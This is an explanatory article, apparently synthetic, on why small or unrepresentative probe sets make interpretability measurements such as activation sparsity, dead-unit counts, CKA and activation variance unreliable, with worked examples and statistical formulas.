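# How small probe sets make interpretability measurements unreliable

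## What is a probe set, and what is being estimated from it?

A probe set is the collection of texts that researchers feed to a neural network to measure what happens inside it. These measurements are part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies a network's internal workings. The result is often a single number or a short claim, such as that a layer is 92% sparse, that two layers have a similarity of 0.9, or that the model's layers form three stages. Unlike a parameter count, which depends only on the network, these results also depend on the texts in the probe set. Measuring the same layer's sparsity with different texts will give a different number, sometimes slightly different and sometimes very different.

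### From text to a table

Before a language model processes text, a separate program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, an English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rare words tend to be split. *The difference between tokens and words*, a post on John D. Cook's website, gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token, and "flugelhorn", which is split into "fl", "ug", "el" and "horn". Spaces and capitals also matter, so "World" at the start of a sentence and "world" in the middle of one are different tokens. Another model may use a different tokenizer, which splits text in different places.

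The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors up through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the arithmetic as a running sum. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, then (leaving out some rescaling)

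$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Each layer outputs one vector per token, and a researcher can also record the vectors inside the attention and MLP parts. Each slot in these vectors is a unit, and the number in it is an activation.

To measure a layer, the researcher runs the whole probe set through the model and stacks the vectors into a table with one row per token and one column per unit. A thousand texts of 500 tokens each, at a site with 4,000 units, produce a table with two billion entries. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one such table at each of 11 sites in every layer, with the rows in the same order so that they could compare any two sites.

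Nobody publishes two billion numbers, so the table has to shrink to one. Here is a toy version with invented values, for the words "plays flugelhorn" and a layer of four units:

| Token | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| fl | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| ug | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| el | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| horn | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.1 |

Twelve of the twenty entries are zero, so the per-token sparsity (the share of units that are inactive on one token, averaged over tokens) is 60%. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which aims to save memory during training by not storing zeros, measured the same quantity in the MLP layers of Nemotron-H-8B, a model whose activation function turns every negative input into an exact zero. The mean over 256 batches of text was 92.73%. This average doesn't show which units were inactive on which tokens.

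### Two meanings of "probe"

Interpretability researchers use the word "probe" for two different things. In much of the literature, a probe is a classifier. Researchers take activations from a layer, label them (noun or verb, say, or true or false), and train a small model to predict the label from the activations. If it succeeds, the information can be read from the activations, though Barez and colleagues stress that the network itself may never use it.

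In the other sense, a probe set is a set of inputs. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), a study of image classifiers, uses "probe dataset" to mean the labelled images that researchers run through a trained model to explain its decisions. Its experiments replaced one probe dataset, ADE20k, with another, Pascal, while keeping the classifier the same. The explanation of why the model recognised a corn field listed "dog" as important with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

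"Probe set" means a set of inputs, and it is less ambiguous to call the trained predictor a "probing classifier". A probing classifier learns from the activations that a set of inputs produces, so a poor choice of inputs will damage it too.

### The target and the estimate

Researchers who measure the sparsity of Nemotron-H on 256 batches almost always want to know how the model behaves on a wider body of text, such as English web pages or Python code. This wider body of text is the population. The target quantity is the value the measurement would take over the entire population, and the value computed from the probe set is an estimate of it.

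This is ordinary statistics, but interpretability papers do not often spell it out. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, do so for circuits, the subsets of a model's components that are said to produce a given behaviour. To score a component $e$, researchers run an input $x$, swap in the activation that $e$ would have had on an altered input $x'$, and record the change in output, $S(e,x,x')$. The target is the average of that score over the whole distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs,

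$$\mu_e = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[S(e,x,x')],$$

and what anyone can compute is the average over a finite dataset. Méloux and colleagues add that researchers seldom publish circuits with any measure of uncertainty.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions used to grade language models the same way, as random draws from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen "super-population" of questions. This assumption is somewhat fictional, since most probe sets are corpora that were easy to download, and Wikipedia, for example, is not a random sample of English. It is still useful because it requires researchers to specify which population the number is supposed to describe. Without a specified population, "the sparsity of this model" has no definite value, so an estimate of it can't be right or wrong.

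An estimate can miss its target because of bias, which is the gap between the target and the average estimate over many probe sets of the same size, all drawn from the right population. For example, centered kernel alignment (CKA) scores how similarly two layers or models arrange the same inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ideally, unrelated representations would score about 0. *TextNCA* (2026), which introduces a language model built from cellular automata, computes CKA on 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text and reports a floor of about 0.20 for random pairs. A reader might take a score of 0.25 for mild similarity, although it is only slightly above that floor. Averaging over more sets of 2,048 tokens would not lower the floor.

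Sampling variance is how much the estimate changes from one draw to the next, and it can be severe. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) studies automatic explanations, in which one language model describes what makes a feature inside another model respond, and a scoring method then grades the description. When only the random draw of texts changed, one popular scoring method, simulation, ranked the features so inconsistently that agreement between draws fell below chance. The sparsity of Nemotron-H varied much less, and the lowest of the 256 batches was only 0.97 percentage points below the mean. Sparsity is an average over a huge number of table entries, so it stabilizes quickly, while a ranking of features by a sensitive score may not stabilize at all.

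Probe sets drawn from different populations can give different results even when both results are good estimates, because they estimate different things. Lee and colleagues compared six language models with versions of them that had received extra training in reasoning, and looked for the run of neighbouring layers whose place in the model's overall organisation had shifted most. They first searched using 87 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, then repeated the search with problems from AIME, a harder contest, using the same models and selection rule. The layers selected with the 2024 AIME problems overlapped the original span in two of the six pairs, and those selected with the 2025 problems overlapped it in none.

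The result is striking, but some of the movement may be sampling variance, because an AIME year has only 30 problems. Drawing a second set of 87 problems from MATH and searching for the span again would show how much it moves when the population stays the same.

Adding more text of the same kind reduces the sampling variance and, for many measures, the bias, but it doesn't correct for a change of population. The close agreement among the Nemotron-H batches is good evidence about the kind of text in those batches, but no evidence about other kinds, such as Hindi or source code.

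### Why 10,000 tokens are not 10,000 observations

Papers usually give the size of a probe set in tokens, which overstates how many independent observations it contains. For example, a probe set of 10,000 tokens might contain 200 from each of 50 texts, one of which is a recipe. A unit that responds to cooking may be active on most of the recipe's 200 tokens and inactive on the other 9,800. Those 200 tokens amount to roughly one independent observation of cooking. Another sample of 50 texts might include no recipes, or three, and the unit's average activation would change sharply.

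Besides sharing subject matter, the rows of one text depend on each other because attention feeds earlier tokens into the vectors of later ones. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence by reconstructing the activation vector at one token as a weighted sum of the vectors before it. The vectors from the preceding 500 tokens accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This figure somewhat overstates the dependence, since 500 vectors span many dimensions and part of any vector will fall within their span by chance (the paper plots a baseline for comparison), but the dependence is still large.

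The correlation between activations in the same text also varies with layer depth. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, computed the average dot product between standardised activations at two positions in a text, for increasing distances between the positions. Across five open models, the correlations summed over distance grew more or less steadily from the early layers to the late ones. At long distances the correlations levelled off above zero, and this plateau remained when the positions within each text were shuffled, so it reflects something the whole text shares, such as its topic. If the growth with depth carries over to the usual summary statistics, as it probably does for simple averages, then the same 10,000 tokens amount to fewer independent observations in a late layer than in an early one. A chart that treats every layer's estimate as equally reliable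 would hide this difference.

Miller gives figures for the loss of precision in a similar case, where test questions share a reading passage. On the benchmark DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.44 points, and accounting for the shared passages raised it to 1.34. One would expect an error three times as large from about a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%, so the loss has to be measured each time. For the 50 texts, the effective number of independent samples lies somewhere between 50, if all the tokens in a text gave the same information, and 10,000, if the tokens were independent of each other.

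One remedy is to take ten tokens from each of 1,000 texts, which gives more independent observations for a similar amount of computing. But Lubana and colleagues also found that activations grow more complex as a text goes on, meaning that it takes more dimensions to describe them at later positions. A probe set of short snippets therefore samples a different population, the model's activations at the beginnings of texts.

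### What the numbers are for

Sparsity measures how few of a layer's units take part in handling a typical token. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, give efficiency, robustness and interpretability as the reasons to care about it. Activation variance measures how widely the activations of a unit or layer spread around their mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo, for instance, judge a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features) by the fraction of this variance it reproduces. According to *Unraveling Syntax* (2025), a high CKA score indicates that two models organise the same tokens similarly even if no individual neurons match, which makes CKA attractive for comparing networks that were trained separately. Researchers also count stages to map where different kinds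 of processing happen. *CAST* (2025), for example, uses a CKA heatmap to divide the layers into three phases: feature extraction, compression and specialization.

A probe set can mislead about any of these through its size, its domain or its tokenization. Using too few texts, however many tokens they contain, adds sampling variance and often bias to the estimate. An estimate from a single domain, such as Wikipedia, describes the model only on that domain, so a reader who treats it as general is unknowingly applying it to a different population.

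Tokenization is easier to overlook, because it can change the sparsity while the text stays the same. In the toy table, "flugelhorn" fills four of the five rows. If it were a single token, with a row like that of "horn", three of the eight remaining entries would be zero, and the sparsity would drop from 60% to 38%. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, work through a related problem with loss, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that has learned nothing and assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens has an average loss of $\log_2 V$ bits per token. That is 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 and 17.6 for one of 200,000, so the model with the smaller vocabulary appears better even though neither has learned anything. The standard fix is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, which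 doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo show that vocabulary size still affects the result. On English web text, untrained models score best with a vocabulary of around 24,000 tokens.

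## Why does measured sparsity depend on how much text is used?

Researchers use the word "sparsity" for several quantities, and only some depend on the amount of text. As a probe set grows, the share of units that are inactive on a typical token stays about the same, but the share that are inactive on every token can fall but not rise, because each new token may activate a unit that was inactive on all the earlier ones.

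### What "sparsity" can mean

Per-token sparsity is easiest to measure in an MLP layer that uses the ReLU activation function, because ReLU turns negative inputs into exact zeros. Most current language models use smoother functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which turn negative inputs into small negative numbers. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,632 units in each MLP layer, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. With ReLU, an average of 911 units were active on each token, a sparsity of 84%. With SiLU, all 5,632 were active, a sparsity of zero. The two versions had similar average accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks (46.4% with ReLU and 47.1% with SiLU).

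For a SiLU or GELU model, then, researchers need a threshold below which an activation counts as inactive. *R-Sparse* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a method for running language models faster, treats a chosen share $s$ of activations as inactive by setting the threshold $t$ so that $P(|X| < t) = s$. The researchers therefore set the sparsity in advance, for example at 50%, and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

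Szatkowski and colleagues keep the largest activations until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the activations are 6, 3, 0.6 and 0.4 and $p$ is 0.9, the 6 and the 3 are kept, and the sparsity, or share of activations set to zero, is 50%. Repeating this for many values of $p$ gives the "critical sparsity", the highest sparsity at which the model keeps at least 99% of its performance.

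The never-active share is the fraction of units that do not activate on any token in the probe set. Papers often call these units "dead", which suggests that they are permanently inactive. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) uses the more precise label "dead on $X_S$", where $X_S$ is the sample of inputs, and notes that a high share may result from an unrepresentative sample.

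The usual measure of sparsity in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is $L_0$, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines as the mean number of active features per token. It partly depends on the trainer's choices, since many SAEs are trained with a penalty on active features, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer of them. But the penalty doesn't fully determine $L_0$. In a toy problem where the true number of active features was 11, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that a wide range of penalties led to an $L_0$ near 11.

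$L_0$ is also a poor guide to how much of an SAE's dictionary is in use. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports results for three SAEs of a standard type on the same layer of the model Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096, 16,384 and 65,536 features. Their $L_0$ values were close, at 75, 68 and 70, but the share of features that activated anywhere in the evaluation set fell from 88% to 51% to 24%.

### A fixed target and a moving one

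Suppose a layer has $m$ units, and unit $j$ is active on a randomly drawn token with probability $p_j$. The expected per-token sparsity on a probe set of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[S_n] = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j.$$

The number of tokens doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so small and large probe sets give the same estimate on average, though the estimate from a small set is noisier. This holds even when the tokens in a text depend on each other, because the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are independent.

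The never-active share behaves differently. A unit counts only if it is silent on all $n$ tokens, and if the tokens are independent this happens with probability $(1-p_j)^n$. The expected share is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[D_n] = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} (1-p_j)^n,$$

which shrinks as $n$ grows. It levels off only when the remaining units are ones that never activate on this kind of text at all.

If a unit is active on one token in 10,000, the probability that it stays inactive is 0.90 over 1,000 tokens, 0.37 over 10,000 and 0.00005 over 100,000. Researchers will therefore probably call the unit dead if they use 1,000 tokens, but almost certainly not if they use 100,000.

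The amount of text used can greatly change the measured sparsity of a whole layer. In the hypothetical layer below, 50% of the units are each active on one token in 20, another 30% on one in 10,000, and the remaining 20% on one in a million.

| Tokens in probe set | Expected per-token sparsity | Expected never-active share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 47% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 31% |
| 100,000 | 97.5% | 18% |
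| 1,000,000 | 97.5% | 7% |
| 10,000,000 | 97.5% | about 0.001% |

No unit in this layer is dead, though a probe set of 1,000 tokens would make nearly half of them look that way.

Real text makes the problem worse, because rare units, like the one that responds to cooking, tend to activate in clusters. Suppose the unit that activates on one token in 10,000 activates 20 times in any text on its subject and never in other texts. If texts are 500 tokens long, one text in 400 must be about the subject. A probe set of 100,000 tokens holds only 200 texts, so the probability that none of them is about the subject, and the unit never activates, is 0.61. If activations were independent across tokens, the probability of seeing none would be 0.00005.

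### How fast the never-active share falls in real models

In *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, Wild and Anderson (2024) trained a small transformer with six layers and 32,768 units in each MLP. They recorded the share of units that were active at least once over a single token, a sequence of 512 tokens, and a batch of 16 sequences (8,192 tokens).

| Layer | Used on one token | Used in 512 tokens | Used in 8,192 tokens |
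|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 54.2% | 73.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

Layer 4 is 97% sparse on a single token, but only 14% of its units stay inactive across the whole batch. The ranking of layers also changes. Layer 4 is the sparsest on one token, but layer 0 is by far the sparsest over 8,192 tokens. Whether early layers are sparser than late ones in the same model can therefore depend on how many tokens are measured.

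The units also activate unevenly. If every unit in layer 4 were independently active on 2.6% of tokens, practically all of them would appear within 512 tokens, but only half did. Some units must activate much more rarely than others, or their activations must cluster in particular texts, and probably both are true. In layer 0, 15 more sequences raised the share of units in use by only about one percentage point, so most of the units that remained inactive either never activate or do so extremely rarely.

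Wild and Anderson tested whether units that are silent over 8,192 tokens are useless. They paused training 5% of the way through, found the units that were silent on one batch (about 30% of the total), and forced them to stay at zero for the rest of training. The model's accuracy didn't measurably change, but performance collapsed when they instead silenced the same number of units at random. This is good evidence that most of the silent units contributed little. However, a unit that matters on one token in 100,000 could be lost without visibly changing average accuracy.

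Cetin and colleagues used a window more than a hundred times as long, counting a unit as dead if it never activated during one whole training step, or just over a million tokens. By this standard, more than 30% of units were dead in their recommended model, which they trained with a mild penalty on the size of activations. A unit with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of activating on each token would almost certainly activate at least once in that window, so the dead units were either truly unused or activated far more rarely than that.

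To reduce the number of dead units, they also nudged those units' weights back towards random values after every training step. This removed almost all the dead units, while the average number of active units per token stayed at 29. Two models with the same per-token sparsity can therefore have very different shares of units that never activate, and neither measure can replace the other.

If some units are inactive on any text, the share that never activates should have a stable floor however much text is used, and *Aurora* (2026) provides evidence for one. It examined Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters and 524,288 MLP neurons, on four datasets, two of web text, one of code and one of mathematics. The number of dead neurons ranged only from 5,626 to 5,633, and at least 99.8% of those found on any one dataset were dead on all four. A neuron that specialised in code would have activated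 on the code dataset, so these neurons are unlikely to specialise in any of the domains tested.

However, *Aurora* could count a neuron as dead even if it sometimes activated. The neuron's typical activation had to be under 5% of the layer's median, and its leverage, a measure of its share in the training updates, had to be under 1% of the average. A neuron that activates at full strength on one token in 10,000 has a root-mean-square activation of only 1% of that strength, so it could meet the activation criterion for being dead. The floor of about 1% dead neurons may therefore include some that activate very rarely.

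Researchers who train SAEs often use longer windows, because many features are meant to activate rarely. Both *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) check whether a feature has activated in the last ten million opportunities. By that standard, the first found at most three dead features out of 16,384 in any run at the checkpoints it recorded, and the second found fewer than 0.025% of features inactive.

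*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also records the share of features that are silent in a single batch, but calls this measure noisy because it often marks rare features as dead. Its main measure uses windows of 10 to 50 million tokens. It also computes a recovery rate, the proportion of silent features in one window that activate in the next. During training, a feature might recover because its weights changed. In a finished model the weights are fixed, so the recovery rate would directly estimate how many "dead" features are only rare.

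Rare features can be worth finding. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for a raised half of the diaphragm that activated on 159 of 500,000 samples and was one of the most interpretable in its SAE. A random probe set of 1,000 samples would miss it about 73% of the time. Studies that require a minimum number of activations systematically exclude such features. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested only features that activated at least 15 times in two million tokens, and notes that this biases its results toward common features.

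Papers count dead units over windows ranging from 8,192 tokens to tens of millions, so their percentages of dead units usually can't be compared.

### Which tokens are in the sample

The per-token sparsity being estimated can change when the mix of tokens changes. To measure how much the mix matters, Cetin and colleagues ran their recommended model on 1,048,576 tokens. On average, a token activated fewer than 30 of the 5,632 units in a layer, a per-token sparsity of about 99.5%. But in every layer, some tokens activated far more units than average, often more than ten times as many.

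Some of the variation was between layers. The first two layers had the fewest active units, and the count peaked around layer 6 of 28. In the version trained without the penalty, the peak was around layer 13, so which layer is least sparse depends on how the model was trained as well as on the text.

The counts also depended on the type of token. Some of the lowest were for fragments of web addresses, such as "doi", "nih" and "gov", and the beginnings of contractions, such as "doesn" and "couldn", which are followed by predictable text. The highest were for words that carry a lot of information about a passage, including "Vermont", "Greeks" and "formaldehyde". A probe set of scraped web pages full of links would therefore look sparser than one of encyclopedia articles, even with the same model and number of tokens. Cetin and colleagues left out tokens that occurred less often than once in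 16,384, so the list doesn't cover the rarest words.

Position also had a strong effect. The number of active units was highest at the first tokens of a sequence and fell steeply after them. (The first token is also a common site of massive activations, values far larger than the rest.) Sequence length therefore affects measured sparsity. About a million tokens in sequences of 2,048 include 512 first tokens, while the same number in snippets of 32 include 32,768, so the snippets would give a lower sparsity.

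Difficulty may matter too, although the evidence concerns another kind of sparsity. Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, studied the vector that a model's final layer produces for the last token of a question. Their main measure, top-$k$% energy, is the share of the vector's energy (the sum of its squared entries) that lies in its largest entries:

$$E_k = \frac{\sum_{j \in L_k} v_j^2}{\sum_{\text{all } j} v_j^2},$$

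where $v_j$ is the vector's $j$-th entry and $L_k$ is the set of the largest $k$% of entries by absolute value. A vector with one entry of 3 and nine entries of 1 has no zeros, so its per-token sparsity is 0%, but its top-10% energy is 50%.

By this measure, harder questions gave sparser vectors. Jin and colleagues found this when they used more difficult mathematics problems, added wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplied context that contradicted what the model had learned, or lengthened the background text. In their test on 10,000 problems from DeepMath-103K, whose difficulty scores run from about 1 to 10, every correlation between difficulty and sparsity had a p-value below $10^{-117}$.

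Such a tiny p-value shows that the trend is real, but not that it is large. With 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce it, and that accounts for about 5% of the variation between problems. Jin and colleagues describe the effect as noisy for single examples and clear for whole datasets. It was weaker and less consistent in the middle layers. A probe set of a few dozen questions could easily miss the trend or show the reverse.

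It is less clear that difficulty causes the sparsity. Extra answer options make a prompt longer, and longer contexts gave sparser vectors, so length could explain part of the result. But Jin and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial facts that all had the same short format. In the largest of these models, unfamiliar combinations of rules still gave sparser vectors than memorised facts, though the difference in top-10% energy was only about half a percentage point. The smaller models showed no clear trend.

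"Harder is sparser" and the finding that informative tokens activate more units can both be true, because they rest on different measurements. The first describes how energy is spread across the final layer's output, while the second counts nonzero units inside the MLP layers. Some SAEs build in the opposite of "harder is sparser". *AdaptiveK* (2025) estimates how complex a text is and allows more active features for complex ones, so a higher $L_0$ on difficult text is a result of its design.

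### Evidence that a small sample can be enough

Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that some sparsity measurements need very little text. For each linear step in Llama-2-7B, they scored how much each input channel contributes to the output through each singular component of the weight matrix (one of the simple patterns that add up to the whole matrix). The score for channel $j$ and component $i$ is $\sigma_i X_j V_{ji}$, where $X_j$ is the channel's activation, $\sigma_i$ is the component's strength, and $V_{ji}$ is the channel's weight in the component. They plotted the scores as heatmaps using between 1 and 1,024 samples of web text, each 4,096 tokens long, and repeated the plots for GitHub code, ArXiv papers, StackExchange questions, and Wikipedia.

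The heatmaps looked very similar at all sample sizes. In each one, most of the large scores were in a small corner, meaning that they belonged to a few channels and components. The heatmaps were compared only by eye, but a large change in the overall concentration would have been visible. The similarity is consistent with averaging over many table entries, and even the smallest sample contained 4,096 tokens.

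Zhang and colleagues sorted the rows and columns by size before plotting, so the plots can't show whether the same channels were important each time. If four channels have importance 9, 1, 0 and 0 on Wikipedia and 0, 0, 1 and 9 on GitHub, sorting makes the two lists identical, even though the most important channel on Wikipedia has no importance on GitHub. The result therefore supports claims about how concentrated a layer's activity is, but not about which units are responsible. It also isn't evidence about the share of units that are never active, because a unit that is silent on one sample and briefly active on another would hardly change the plots.

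Some indirect evidence suggests that the settings carry over to other text. Zhang and colleagues used 16 samples of web text to tune their method for each layer, then tested Llama-2-7B on eight reasoning tasks. At 50% sparsity, its average accuracy fell only from 65.9% to 64.1%. But accuracy dropped almost five points on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and did not change on OpenBookQA (science questions).

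Szatkowski and colleagues found the same unevenness in critical sparsity across tasks, and argue that it casts doubt on methods that calibrate thresholds on a small dataset. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, the critical sparsity of the activations inside the MLP ranged from 51% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, to 83% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. These figures are compatible with the heatmaps because small activations can matter more for one task than for another even when the overall concentration of activity stays the same.

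Claims about particular units seem to need much more text. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) searched for neurons that behave alike in two separately trained models, Pythia-6.9B and OPT-6.7B, using between a thousand and 100 million tokens. The set of matching neurons became more stable with more tokens, and the main experiments used ten million to balance stability against the amount of computation required.

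## Why can a few tokens decide activation variance?

Per-token sparsity counts every active entry equally, whether its value is 0.1 or 1,000. Variance squares each value's distance from the mean, so if a unit's mean is near zero, one activation of 1,000 adds about as much as a million activations of 1. Many language models produce values that large on a handful of tokens, so the measured variance depends mostly on how many of those tokens the probe set contains.

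### Variance of a unit, a layer and a direction

If $x_{tj}$ is the activation of unit $j$ on token $t$, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the unit's mean over $n$ tokens, the unit's sample variance is

$$s_j^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(x_{tj}-\bar{x}_j)^2.$$

A layer's variance is the sum of its units' variances. The raw value means little by itself, so researchers usually report shares of it, such as the fraction along a single direction in activation space. The direction with the largest share is the first principal component, or PC1.

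If a sparse autoencoder turns the activation vector $x_t$ into the reconstruction $\hat{x}_t$, the share of variance it explains is

$$1-\frac{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\hat{x}_t\rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert x_t-\bar{x}\rVert^2}.$$

A few enormous activations inflate the total variance, which is the denominator in the fraction of variance explained. An SAE that reproduces those few values well can therefore score highly while reconstructing everything else badly. CKA also multiplies activations together, so a few large values can dominate it too.

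### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues named and described these extreme values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran short sentences through Llama-2-7B and looked at the output of a middle layer, which had about 40,000 entries per sentence. The median size was about 0.2, but the four largest entries were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The other sizes they list imply that these four entries account for at least 95% of the sum of squares.

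"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" defines an activation as massive if its size is over 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median size. In Llama-2-7B, such values appeared in only two units, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In Llama-2-13B they appeared only on the first token, while in some other models they also appeared on commas and on words such as "and" and "of". The values hardly depended on the text. Over 100 texts, the largest activation in Llama-2-7B averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

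According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLP blocks create the massive activations. Later layers only add to the running sum, so the values persist through the middle of the network.

The models rely on these massive activations, which aren't measurement errors. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in Llama-2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%, about what guessing would give. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. Replacing the massive activations with their averages also had no effect, which suggests that the model uses them as constants.

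Newer models vary widely in their largest activation. Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded this value in 24 models from eight families (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). Their probe set had 5,000 samples of web text, code, mathematics, reference works and multilingual text, totaling about 19.5 million tokens. They cut the samples to between 256 and 4,096 tokens, with 93% at 4,096, and tokenized the same text separately for each family.

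Twenty of the 24 models had massive activations by the 2024 definition. The peaks ranged from the low hundreds in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma-3-27B. Within a family, larger models usually had higher peaks, but size alone doesn't explain the range. Qwen3-32B reached 35,328, while the similarly sized Qwen3.5-27B stayed below 2,000.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the four models that didn't meet the definition, had a peak activation of 7,968. It didn't qualify because the median activation on that token was also high, at 13.9, so the peak was only about 570 times the median. A value that large can still dominate a variance, so a model that doesn't meet the definition isn't necessarily safe to measure.

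### How uncertain is a measured variance?

For $n$ independent tokens, the sampling variance of the sample variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s^2)=\sigma^4\left[\frac{2}{n-1}+\frac{\kappa}{n}\right],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance and $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis, a measure of how much the distribution is dominated by extreme values:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}-3.$$

The factor $\sigma^4$ only sets the scale. Dividing by it and taking the square root gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a fraction of the true variance.

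The term $2/(n-1)$ is the error when activations are normally distributed, so that $\kappa$ is 0. With 1,000 tokens, this is a relative error of about 4.5%. The term $\kappa/n$ is the additional error from extreme values. When $\kappa$ is 2, it roughly doubles the sampling variance, which raises the relative error for 1,000 tokens to only about 6.3%. But massive activations can raise $\kappa$ to the hundreds or thousands.

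Suppose a unit's activation is 0 on ordinary tokens and 1,000 on one token in 1,000, at random. With $p=0.001$, its true variance is $1{,}000^2\times p(1-p)=999$, and its excess kurtosis is $1/(p(1-p))-6\approx 995$. For a probe set of 1,000 independent tokens, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{999}+\frac{995}{1{,}000}}\approx 1.00,$$

or about 100%. The possible results show what this means in practice:

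| Extreme tokens in the probe set | Probability | Measured variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 |
| 1 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 18% | about 2,000 |
| 3 or more | 8% | about 3,000 or more |

When extreme values are this rare, $\kappa$ is close to $1/p$, so the relative error is close to $1/\sqrt{np}$. Since $np$ is the expected number of extreme tokens, precision depends almost entirely on how many of them the probe set contains. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 extreme tokens, which requires about 100,000 tokens in total, compared with about 200 for a normally distributed unit.

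The formula may also understate the uncertainty, because researchers have to estimate $\kappa$ from the same probe set. In the 37% of cases with no extreme token, the data don't show that the unit ever reaches 1,000, so the estimated variance and its error bar are both small.

### The effect of text length

Massive activations usually don't occur at random. If a model produces one on the first token of every text, a larger share of tokens will have one when the texts are shorter.

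Suppose a dimension is near 0 on ordinary tokens and 1,000 on the first token of each text. In texts of 20 tokens, one token in 20 is extreme, and the variance is $1{,}000^2\times 0.05\times 0.95=47{,}500$. In texts of 1,000 tokens, it is $1{,}000^2\times 0.001\times 0.999$, or about 1,000. The measured variance falls by a factor of almost 50, although the model and its response to each kind of token haven't changed.

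Repeating the measurement wouldn't reveal the problem. Every probe set of 20-token texts has exactly one first token in 20, so every repetition gives about 47,500. The two results differ because they describe different populations, and an error bar computed within one population won't show that difference.

The dimension's share of the layer's variance also changes with text length. If the layer's other dimensions have a combined variance of 2,000 at both lengths, this dimension accounts for 96% of the layer's variance with the short texts and 33% with the long ones.

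Real models can change just as much. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance in a middle layer of Pythia-160M, using 100,000 tokens each time. The share was 88% when they split the text into pieces of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049. If each piece contains a fixed number of extreme tokens, the ratio of PC1's variance to all other variance should fall about fourfold at each step. It fell 3.5-fold and then 4.0-fold, which is close. (The longest pieces were made of several texts joined together, so the match could be partly luck.)

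PC1's share depends on the actual length of the texts, which can be well below the permitted maximum. In another test, Delisle and Tan ran GPT-2 on separate Wikipedia passages and raised the maximum from 128 tokens to 512. PC1's share fell only from 96.7% to 95.6%. Most passages were short, so the higher limit increased the total number of tokens by only about 30%.

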